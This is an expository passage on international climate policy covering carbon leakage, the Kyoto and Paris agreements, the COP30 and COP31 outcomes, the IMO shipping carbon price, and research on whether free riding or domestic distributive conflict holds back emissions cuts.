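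The California and Brussels effects usually involve rules about a product, so imports must meet them too and domestic firms are at no disadvantage in their home market. A carbon price on steelmaking applies to the production process instead. Steel from a dirty foreign mill looks the same as steel from a clean one, and unless there is a border charge, its maker can sell it in Europe without paying for the emissions. The industries most exposed to leakage therefore benefit least from the two effects. Small countries get little help either, because a company can ignore a market that makes up 1% of its sales.

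### Who makes the solar panels?

Clean technology is the usual example of environmental policy creating an industry instead of driving one away. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every stage of making solar panels. In 2024 China made over three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide and more than 70% of the electric cars. The European Union built roughly one electric car in seven, but it makes few solar cells. Its best-known battery company, Northvolt of Sweden, went bankrupt in 2025.

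A country can go first on climate policy and still lose the industry, as Germany did with solar. From 2000 it guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years, which created much of the early demand for panels. A German company, Q-Cells, briefly became the world's largest maker of solar cells. But Chinese companies, supported by cheap loans and land, expanded much faster and sold to the same customers at lower prices. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in 2012. Germany's policy helped make solar power cheap worldwide, but most of the factories ended up in China.

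China's electric-car industry also owes more to industrial policy than to limits on emissions. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the government spent about $230 billion supporting the industry between 2009 and 2023. For several years, buyers could get a subsidy only if the car's battery came from an approved supplier, and the approved suppliers were Chinese. Regulation also contributed, by requiring carmakers to earn credits for producing electric cars under a scheme modelled partly on California's. But China's national carbon market opened only in 2021, when the country already dominated solar manufacturing.

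China's example shows that a government can help the climate while pursuing national advantage, but it is weak evidence that governments will accept restraint, which by definition involves sacrifice. China built its clean industries without giving up coal, and it burns more than half of the world's coal.

### The cost that governments fear

Governments must decide on a rule before anyone can measure what it costs, and much of their information comes from the companies that will have to pay. In May 2026 the European Round Table for Industry (ERT 2026), a lobby group for large European companies, asked the EU to phase out free allowances more slowly from 2028 and to end them "significantly later than 2034". The companies may sincerely expect to lose business, but they would benefit from free allowances even if they expected no loss. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that meeting an environmental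 target usually costs less than expected, because firms find cheaper ways to do it.

Investors have more reason to be accurate, since they lose money if they're wrong. *Climate policy is costly for firms* (Shi, Zhang and Meinerding, 2026) examined European share prices around December 2022, when EU negotiators agreed on the border charge. Shares in companies with foreign suppliers in the affected industries fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to others. These companies' total loss was a little over €1 billion, years before anyone had to pay the charge. Investors expected the charge to have a real but manageable cost.

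The argument about restraint depends only on the cost that governments expect. A minister who believes a rule will close the steelworks has the same reason to weaken it whether or not she is right. If she exempts the steelworks, nobody learns whether it would have survived the rule. If her fear is exaggerated, better evidence or the example of a country that regulates first could change her mind. If it is accurate, she needs compensation for the steelworkers or an agreement that also binds the steelworks' competitors.

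## What have the climate agreements achieved?

Since 1991, governments have been trying to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases that bind their competitors as well as themselves. They have produced a framework treaty and two treaties to carry it out, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Meanwhile the world's emissions rose from roughly 38 billion tonnes in 1990 to 58.4 billion in 2025. (Both figures convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

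A treaty can slow the rise in emissions without ending it, so a fair test is to compare emissions with what they would have been without the treaty. People who doubt that governments can restrain themselves often look only at the rise.

### A convention with an aim

The members of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, but did not define how much warming would be dangerous. Every member must report its emissions. Only the rich countries agreed to limit theirs, with a non-binding aim of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States, Japan and Canada all missed this target and faced no penalty.

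The convention also set up a yearly meeting, the Conference of the Parties, or COP. Member countries have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined objectors can block almost any decision.

### Kyoto's binding limits

At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments accepted that the aim was too weak. They agreed to negotiate binding limits, but only for rich countries, which had emitted most of the greenhouse gas and could best afford to cut. The Kyoto Protocol gave just under forty rich and formerly communist countries a legally binding cap for the years 2008 to 2012, on average about 5% below their 1990 emissions. The countries of the European Union together had to cut by 8% and Japan by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and China and India had no cap.

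A country could meet its cap by cutting emissions at home, buying spare allowances from another capped country, or paying for a project that cut emissions in a poorer country. If it still exceeded its cap, it had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and it could not sell allowances in the meantime. A country that exceeded its cap by 10 million tonnes, for example, would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

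The penalty was weak because it applied only to a country that stayed in the treaty and accepted another cap. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions rose well above their 1990 level. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that compliance would have meant spending about C$14 billion on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the commitment period ended, and Canada paid nothing.

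The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that didn't also require developing countries to limit their emissions. The other signatories went ahead without the United States.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied. Nine of them emitted more than their caps allowed and covered the difference with allowances and credits. Perlo (2025) claims in *After Paris*, an opinion piece on what AI diplomats should learn from climate talks, that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, but the final accounts don't support this.

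Those nine countries are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, since they could have left as Canada did. But most of the overall success came from a generous starting point. The 36 countries beat their combined target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and his co-authors attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus that Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours held because their industries had collapsed after 1990, before the protocol existed.

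Governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto Protocol caps for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new caps, so the second round covered only about 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment that set the caps did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, because too few countries had ratified it earlier.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

If a country complied with Kyoto, its emissions might have fallen anyway. Economists compare countries that had caps with countries that had none to find out what Kyoto changed. This is difficult because countries chose whether to accept a cap, and a country whose heavy industry was already shrinking had less to lose by accepting.

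Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to help separate the effect of Kyoto from declines in emissions that were already under way in the countries that joined Kyoto. Governments that favour international treaties tended to join both the court and Kyoto, but joining the court has no direct effect on how much coal a country burns.

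Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto cap reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But it did not reduce the country's *carbon footprint*, which counts the emissions from making everything its residents consume, at home or abroad. The ratio of emissions embodied in imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on global emissions.

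Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, also found a reduction of about 7%. She used countries without caps to estimate the trends that drive emissions everywhere. She then projected what each capped country would have emitted without the protocol, based on how its emissions had responded to those trends earlier. Her estimate is compatible with Aichele and Felbermayr's, although her title seems to contradict them. She measured emissions inside each country's borders, so a steelworks that moved to an uncapped country would count as a success.

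*Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, 2017) found very little evidence of any effect. It compared each major emitter separately with a weighted average of uncapped countries whose past emissions had followed a similar path. A recession or a mild winter can shift one country's emissions by several per cent, so an effect of 7% is hard to distinguish from chance in one country's data. Averaging over many countries makes such an effect easier to detect, which is probably the main reason Maamoun found one.

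All of these comparisons assume that Kyoto didn't affect emissions in the uncapped countries, but it may have. Suppose a factory emitting 5 million tonnes moves from a capped country to an uncapped one. The capped country's emissions fall by 10 million tonnes relative to the other's, though the world's emissions haven't changed. Kyoto's payments for projects in poorer countries skewed the comparisons the other way, because they lowered emissions in uncapped countries and so hid part of the treaty's effect.

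The large leakage that Aichele and Felbermayr found also fits poorly with the early evidence from Europe's carbon market. Their data end in 2007, before Kyoto's caps took effect, and cover the years in which China's exports grew fastest. Kyoto probably cut emissions by several per cent in the countries it bound, but how much it reduced global emissions remains unsettled.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

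Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would include the United States and China, but they failed to produce a treaty. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and a few others objected, so under the consensus rule the conference could only "take note" of the accord, which was not legally binding.

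The accord did, however, invite each country to submit its own target. Within months, countries responsible for about 80% of the world's emissions had done so, including China and the United States, a much larger share than Kyoto's binding caps had ever covered.

The Paris Agreement made that approach permanent. It requires every member, rich or poor, to submit a pledge every five years, adopt policies aimed at achieving it, and report regularly on its progress. Each country decides what to promise. Members also review their combined progress every five years, and their next pledges are supposed to reflect the result. If a member breaks the rules, a committee of experts may offer advice, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

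American law helped to shape this design. Barack Obama could join without the Senate's approval only if the treaty imposed no new binding limit on emissions. On the final evening his lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" make absolute cuts. They insisted on "should", and the conference passed the change off as the correction of a typing error.

The design also made the Paris Agreement easy to leave. Trump's second withdrawal from it took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month he had signed a memorandum ordering the United States out of 66 international bodies and treaties, including the Framework Convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect at least a year after formal notice, so the country could not leave before January 2027. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new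 Senate vote.

### Pledges and emissions now

The third round of pledges, covering the years to 2035, was due in February 2025, but the great majority of members missed the deadline. China promised to bring its emissions 7–10% below their peak, its first promise of an absolute cut. The European Union promised to cut its emissions to 66–72% below 1990 levels. The United States promised 61–66% below 2005 levels in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but that pledge is no longer in effect.

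By October 2026 about two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, according to the *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the UN Environment Programme's yearly comparison of pledges with goals. If every country kept its pledge, global emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% lower than in 2025.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. UNEP now regards exceeding 1.5°C as unavoidable. On the lowest path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, three or four times the cut countries have promised.

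The report's projections of warming by 2100 depend on how far one believes the promises, as the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) sets out:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
| Keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their later net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

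When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected warming of 3–3.5°C. The outlook has improved since then, but it is worse than in 2025, when UNEP expected the pledges to lead to 2.3–2.5°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that UNEP report co-author Anne Olhoff attributed the higher projection to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. Emissions in the United States rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than in any other country, as demand for electricity grew and power stations burned more coal.

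The withdrawal also distorted one of the report's measures, the gap between what governments promise and what their policies would deliver. The gap appears to have narrowed, largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge, which the United States wasn't keeping, with current American policy, so the American shortfall no longer counts.

It is unclear how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the Paris Agreement. UNEP writes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that there is evidence that climate policies are reducing emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, estimated in 2022 that such policies were preventing several billion tonnes of emissions a year. But many of the policies were national, and some, such as Germany's support for solar power, came before the agreement.

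The effect of Paris is harder to measure than that of Kyoto. Researchers could compare countries that Kyoto capped with those it didn't, but nearly every country joined Paris, so there is no comparison group. Comparing the two treaties with each other doesn't help much either. Kyoto set binding limits for a few countries, while Paris lets every country choose its own, but this difference in design may have little to do with the difference in results. China's emissions more than doubled between the two signings, and renewable power has become far cheaper since Paris was signed. The record of two main treaties is also a poor guide to what other designs could do, particularly binding limits on every large emitter, which no treaty has yet set.

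### Belém and Antalya

COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, shows how little the consensus rule now allows. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, a goal all members had endorsed in principle two years earlier in Dubai. Oil producers and others opposed the plan, and the final decision didn't mention fossil fuels. It did call for tripling, by 2035, the money that helps poorer countries adapt to a warmer climate. The United States sent no official delegation.

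COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall political agreement. The last draft of the proposed Antalya Pact acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, and the text has no standing without consensus.

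Participants disagree about who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the move away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries against rich ones. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a similar account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted wording on fossil fuels from earlier COPs, and the EU then objected to passages on trade. The EU replied that it could not support a text that weakened earlier commitments. Whichever account is right, a party that wanted a stronger agreement vetoed this one,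 so a failed summit isn't always evidence that governments wanted to do less.

Delegates agreed on 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets, the future of a fund for adaptation, and support for workers in declining industries. But they failed to agree on a programme for speeding up emissions cuts, on guidance about what national pledges should contain, and on how the conference should take decisions. Those items automatically return to the agenda at COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027. Members' duties under the Paris Agreement are unchanged.

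### A carbon price for ships

Shipping is the industry in which governments have come closest to setting binding limits for everyone. Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly on the high seas. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency whose members can decide by vote, regulates them through a pollution treaty called MARPOL. The treaty's air-pollution rules have 108 parties, and ships registered under their flags make up 97% of merchant shipping by tonnage. Ports also apply the rules to visiting ships from countries that haven't joined, so a shipowner gains little by changing flags.

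In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework. According to IMO (2025), it would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which emit 85% of the industry's carbon dioxide. It would set two limits on the greenhouse gas a ship may emit per unit of energy, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. Ships above the limits would pay into a fund that would reward the cleanest ships and support poorer countries.

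The draft set the stricter limit for 2028 at 17% below the industry's 2008 average, and the looser one at 4% below. A ship that still runs at the 2008 average and emits 100 tonnes would pay nothing on the first 83 tonnes, $100 a tonne on the next 13 and $380 a tonne on the last four. The total would be $2,820, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The limits would then tighten every year.

Carbon Brief reported that the United States walked out of the April talks, calling the plan "blatantly unfair". Saudi Arabia called for a vote and lost it by 63 to 16. The EU, China, India and Japan were among those that voted for the plan. Several Pacific island states abstained because they thought the price was too low.

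Formal adoption, which needs a two-thirds majority, was due in October. Before then, the United States campaigned against the plan. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) reports that the United States made threats in April, in August and on the eve of the October meeting, when it listed measures it might take against countries that voted for the plan, including port fees, visa restrictions, sanctions and bans on ships entering American ports. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott urged the administration to use its trade leverage, noting that many of the plan's supporters were then negotiating trade deals with the United States.

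Those threats are on the public record, but the evidence for others comes from anonymous diplomats. Nine told a reporter, whose article appeared in The San Juan Daily Star, that the threats included barring an Asian country's sailors from going ashore in American ports and Caribbean diplomats from entering the United States. They also said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had telephoned officials himself. Eight European envoys, officials and observers gave similar accounts in E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, including one of delegates being summoned to the American embassy in London.

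On 17 October 2025, before the committee could vote on adoption, Singapore suggested a delay and Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning for a year. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025), Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* and MarineLink record how countries moved between the two votes:

| | April 2025: approve the framework | October 2025: delay it |
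|---|---|---|
| For | 63 | 57 |
| Against | 16 | 49 |
| Abstained | 24 | 21 |
| China, India, Panama | For | For |
| Japan, South Korea, Greece, Cyprus | For | Abstained |
| Most EU countries | For | Against |
| Saudi Arabia, Russia | Against | For |

The motion would have failed if four of the 57 had voted the other way. Writing in India Shipping News, researchers at University College London at first took the changed votes as evidence that American threats had worked (*Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). After another week of talks, they still considered American and Saudi pressure central, but wrote that the full explanation for the shift was hard to untangle (*Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*). China, which is harder to intimidate than Panama, may have had its own reasons to prefer a delay.

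The American campaign against the shipping charge doesn't fit the ten-country example very well, in which an outsider gains when others cut. The United States could not simply stay out and benefit, because American importers and exporters would have paid the charge through higher freight rates and producers of marine fuel would have lost sales. Trump's officials objected to the cost for American consumers and energy companies, and they tried to stop other countries from adopting the charge at all.

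Support for the IMO's Net-Zero Framework recovered for a while in 2026. At the spring meeting, 59 states backed the original text as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for the delay, according to *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, another account by the University College London researchers. Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, a State Department release, claimed that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without a carbon price. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework survived another round of talks in September largely intact.

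In November, however, several delegations argued that MARPOL's air-pollution rules don't permit compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the committee postponed its decision a second time. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries and said most still backed the core of the design.

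Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) reports that before the meeting, nine international shipping bodies had called for worldwide rules because their members must order ships now without knowing what emissions will cost. A worldwide rule would also charge their members' competitors, which removes much of an industry's usual reason to resist. Talks will continue in 2027, and no carbon price can begin before 2029, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. The United States has instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme for fuels including liquefied natural gas.

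## Is free riding what holds climate policy back?

Economists usually blame free riding for the weakness of climate treaties. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* cites two prominent examples. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, wrote in 2015 that treaties had largely failed because countries have strong incentives to free ride. In 2017, Martin Weitzman of Harvard called overcoming free riding "the core problem".

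Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that there is little evidence that free riding is what holds climate policy back. They examined data on national policies, archives and interviews with policymakers, and concluded that climate policy depends mainly on *distributive conflict*, the struggle between a policy's domestic winners and losers.

Governments that free ride neglect the rest of the world because they are looking after their own countries. If the obstacle is distributive conflict instead, governments may not be looking after their own countries either.

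### Winners and losers at home

Suppose that closing a country's coal mines would cost the owners and miners $100 million a year, and would save each of the country's 30 million other residents $5 in medical bills and storm damage. The country would gain $50 million a year, without counting any benefit to foreigners. But the owners and miners have a great deal at stake, so they hire lobbyists, fund candidates and vote on the issue, while few of the other residents would make any effort over $5.

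A country would gain from closing its mines even if no other country closed its own, so if the mines stay open, free riding isn't the reason. In the ten-country example, by contrast, a country that cut emissions alone lost $30.

Aklin and Mildenberger took three predictions from the strongest form of the free-riding account and compared them with those of the distributive conflict account.

| Situation | If free riding is the main obstacle | If distributive conflict is the main obstacle |
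|---|---|---|
| No treaty polices free riders | Governments do very little | Governments act wherever supporters of climate policy are strong enough |
| Other countries adopt policies | Governments act in return | Governments respond mainly to politics at home |
| A major emitter defects | Others retaliate by cutting less | Others mostly carry on |

### Carbon taxes before Kyoto

By 1995 Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark had all introduced carbon taxes. No treaty then in force obliged them to.

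Other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States, the largest emitter, withdrew in 2001, rather than retaliating by dropping their own cuts. This suggests that their willingness to cut emissions did not depend on American cuts. They finished negotiating the treaty's rules eight months after the withdrawal, and the European Union and Japan ratified it in 2002. The EU opened its carbon market in January 2005, knowing that American competitors would face no similar charge. Aklin and Mildenberger found that countries continued to adopt climate policies after the American exit.

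Japan's later behaviour fits their account less well. In 2010 it refused a second Kyoto cap, arguing that the capped countries produced only 27% of the world's energy-related emissions and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The EU also made part of its effort conditional. In 2007 it promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable promises. Its failure to move to 30% looks like reciprocity, but domestic conflict could also explain it, because Poland and much of European heavy industry opposed the higher target.

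### Why the Senate voted 95–0

The usual evidence that Americans feared free riders is the Byrd–Hagel resolution of July 1997, in which the Senate opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

Aklin and Mildenberger interpret the resolution as a product of domestic conflict, in which China's exemption gave opponents of climate policy a respectable reason to resist a treaty. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal-mining state. The resolution also rejected any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, so an opponent could have invoked it even against a treaty that bound China. The 95 votes don't show what treaty each senator would have accepted, because senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution.

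George W. Bush's change of position is better evidence for their view. During the 2000 election campaign, he promised to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations. In March 2001, two months after taking office, he dropped the promise and rejected Kyoto, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India. But Kyoto had exempted them since 1997, before he made the promise. By March 2001, he was under more pressure from coal and electricity companies and from Republicans in Congress. Later that year, State Department officials preparing to meet the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and other industries, wrote in their notes that the president had rejected Kyoto partly because of the group's input.

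Politicians also talk about other countries differently depending on their audience. When Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates strengthened their pledges in 2022, their governments described climate change as a collective action problem more often at UN conferences than in announcements at home.

Australia's climate policy has changed with its governments. The conservative prime minister John Howard refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and his Labor successor, Kevin Rudd, ratified it in December 2007. Labor introduced a carbon price in 2012, and Tony Abbott's conservative government abolished it two years later. Events abroad in those years don't explain these reversals.

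Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002, after the United States, its largest trading partner, had left and over the objections of Alberta, the province that produces most of its oil. It later withdrew under Stephen Harper, who represented a constituency in Calgary, Alberta's largest city. However, Harper's ministers also said that Canadian rules should match American ones to avoid putting Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The Canadian case therefore supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument about retaliation, but it doesn't show that foreign competition was irrelevant.

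### Why a free rider may still act

Two other political scientists, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), disputed the test in *Comment*. They argued that standard models of free riding don't imply that countries do nothing without a treaty, or that they reciprocate. If that is right, the carbon taxes of the early 1990s and the lack of retaliation in 2001 are not evidence for or against free riding.

The ten-country example supports their point about retaliation. In it, a cut is worth $20 to the country that makes it, whatever the others do. When one country stops cutting, the others have no reason to change their behaviour, because each was already doing what was best for itself. Countries in the model retaliate only if they have made a deal that depends on punishing cheats.

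Changing the example slightly shows why a free rider may cut emissions without a treaty. Suppose a country can make four cuts, each of which prevents $200 of damage spread evenly over the ten countries. Insulating public buildings costs $5, closing an old power station $15, making cleaner steel $60 and switching to a new aircraft fuel $150. A selfish government makes the first two cuts because each saves the country $20 in damage, more than it costs. It rejects cleaner steel and the new fuel, although they would bring the world net gains of $140 and $50.

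A country with two climate policies can still be free riding on steel and aircraft fuel, which an observer who only counted policies might miss. Chen and Zeckhauser describe this as "cheap riding". Local benefits give even a selfish government reason to make more emissions cuts, because closing a coal plant also clears the air in the nearest city.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) argued in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence for free riding was still missing. Their complaint is fair, because if the free-riding account allows countries to copy one another, ignore one another or make up for one another's failures, nobody can test it by watching how they react to one another. Its defenders need to name something it rules out.

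If free riding holds climate policy back, larger countries that bear more of the damage should, other things being equal, set a higher price on carbon. Carbon prices in 2020 did not show this pattern once other differences between countries were taken into account. The pledges made before the Paris conference did, but carbon prices deserve more weight because they are policies in force. However, carbon prices do not capture the policies of countries such as the United States that rely on subsidies and technical standards instead.

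Sweden shows that a small country can tax carbon far more than its self-interest justifies. It has roughly 1% of the world's economy. If it also suffers 1% of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, then even the Biden administration's estimate of $190 in global damage per tonne would justify a Swedish tax of only about $2 on selfish grounds. In 1991 Sweden set its tax at 250 kronor a tonne, worth about $40 at the time.

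The tax was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the government halved an existing energy tax and cut income taxes in the same reform. From 1993, manufacturers paid only a quarter of the full rate. Households, which couldn't easily move abroad and had no comparable lobby, paid the full rate.

### Countries that act together

Many models of free riding predict that if each extra cut in emissions is worth less than the one before, a country will do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found instead that countries do more when others do more.

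Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, tested whether a country was more likely to pass a climate law in the year after other countries had passed many. He used a database of climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024, compared each country with itself over time, and allowed for its own long-term trend. In an average year, about a third of countries passed at least one law. A country's chance of passing one was about 19 percentage points higher when the others had passed twice as many laws the year before.

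The number of laws is a poor measure of how demanding they are, so Melnick also used two indexes of how strict climate and environmental policies are. One covers 40 countries, and the other covers 49 countries and the EU. In both, when the average score of the other countries rose by one point, a country's own score was more than 0.8 points higher the following year.

These results don't show that countries influence one another, because solar panels became cheaper for everyone and the same summits put pressure on many governments at once. Melnick describes the results as correlations.

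To get closer to cause and effect, he examined American presidential elections. If countries compensate for one another, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. There was no detectable change after Trump's victory, but after Biden's, a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of around 12%.

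The result for 2020 held when Melnick allowed for monthly effects and separate trends in each country. But it relies on data from about four years on either side of the election, which includes the pandemic and the spending packages that followed. Parliaments also take months or years to write a law, so a sudden response to an American election is less plausible.

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. In his model, two countries act in turn. Neither knows whether moving to clean energy will be worthwhile, but each has some private information about it. When the first country makes a large effort, the second infers that the first has encouraging information. The second then has a reason to do less, because part of the work is done, but also a reason to do more, because the work looks more worthwhile.

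A simplified numerical version shows how either reason can prevail. The second country's benefit is *v* times the square root of the two countries' total effort, where *v* measures how large a return it expects from clean energy. Each unit of its own effort costs it 1, so it does best when total effort is (*v*/2)².

- If *v* is 4, the country wants a total of 4 units. When the first country provides 1 unit, it provides 3.
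- If the first country provides 2 units and *v* stays at 4, the second provides only 2. It free rides on the extra unit.
- If seeing the first country provide 2 units raises *v* to 5, the second wants a total of 6.25 and provides 4.25.

In this example, learning outweighs free riding only if *v* rises above about 4.5. With a smaller rise, the second country would do less than before.

The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence that efforts rise together. Melnick used surveys from 31 countries in Europe and Latin America and found that policies were stricter in places and years in which more people considered climate change serious. But these surveys measured worry about the climate, not confidence that clean energy will pay. He also used a survey of about 900 climate negotiators and scientists. Countries whose pledges these experts rated as more ambitious later had stricter policies,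 but that could simply mean that the experts were good judges.

Hale (2018) also rejects the view that free riding is what holds climate policy back, and argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that early action can make it easier for other countries to follow. Germany's support for solar power did this by making panels cheaper.

Neither Melnick's results nor Hale's argument shows that countries do enough. As Melnick points out, governments that act at the same time may still ignore the harm they do to foreigners. Ten countries could each go from one cut to two in the same year, even though the world would be better off if each made four.

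*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas* compares countries' pledges with earlier projections of their emissions. For every tonne that the United States pledged to cut by 2030, the rest of the world pledged to cut between 2.5 and 3.9 tonnes. For 2050, the figure was between 7 and 10.8 tonnes. These ratios also call for caution, because other countries might have pledged the same cuts regardless of what the United States did.

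### Do voters insist that others go first?

A democratic government can credibly threaten to stop cutting emissions only if its voters would let it. Aklin and Mildenberger cite surveys in which more than 60% of Americans wanted their country to cut emissions whatever other countries did. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) puts the figure at about 80% for 2002 to 2013, partly because it leaves out people with no opinion. Only 13% wanted to wait for other countries.

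Attitudes elsewhere were similar. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of respondents wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less. Before the Copenhagen summit, the World Bank asked people in 16 countries, including China and India, what their country should do if the talks succeeded and if they failed. On average, 86% supported action either way.

People can easily support climate action in a survey if they don't expect to pay for it. Tingley and Tomz therefore looked separately at respondents to the World Bank's survey who expected energy prices to rise, and found them at least as willing to act as the rest. Their support might still weaken once they had to pay the higher prices.

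Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans how much fossil fuel the United States should use, depending on what other countries did. They scored the answers from –100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use steady, 64 if they cut it a little and above 70 if they cut it a lot. It barely moved from 53 if other countries burned more. The sample contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was much the same in both parties.

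These respondents would follow other countries' lead in cutting emissions, but wouldn't retaliate by cutting less if others failed to cut. That makes a threat to stop cutting after another country cheats even harder to believe. Respondents were more willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluter had broken a treaty.

Governments often promise to do more if others do, as the EU did in 2007. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such offers in three experiments in ten large emitters. Only unconditional pledges made people abroad want more ambitious policies from their own governments. Requests for money or technology won foreign support only when combined with an ambitious unconditional pledge. Conditional offers did more to build support at home than to win concessions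 abroad.

Other research suggests people do care what foreigners do. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed an experiment by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which some people preferred agreements that included many countries. This preference was about as strong when the agreement would cost their household more. *The social dilemma of climate policy* reports a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States. Even respondents who worried about climate change were reluctant to support climate policies at home if they believed people in the other country opposed such policies. The survey measured these beliefs rather than changing them, so it can't establish whether distrust caused the reluctance.

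Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025) review the literature in *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* They still treat climate change as a collective action problem, and focus on beliefs about other people's behaviour and expectations. This is compatible with the surveys if most people would act alone but a minority need reassurance that others will act too, because that minority's votes may decide whether a policy that raises energy prices passes.

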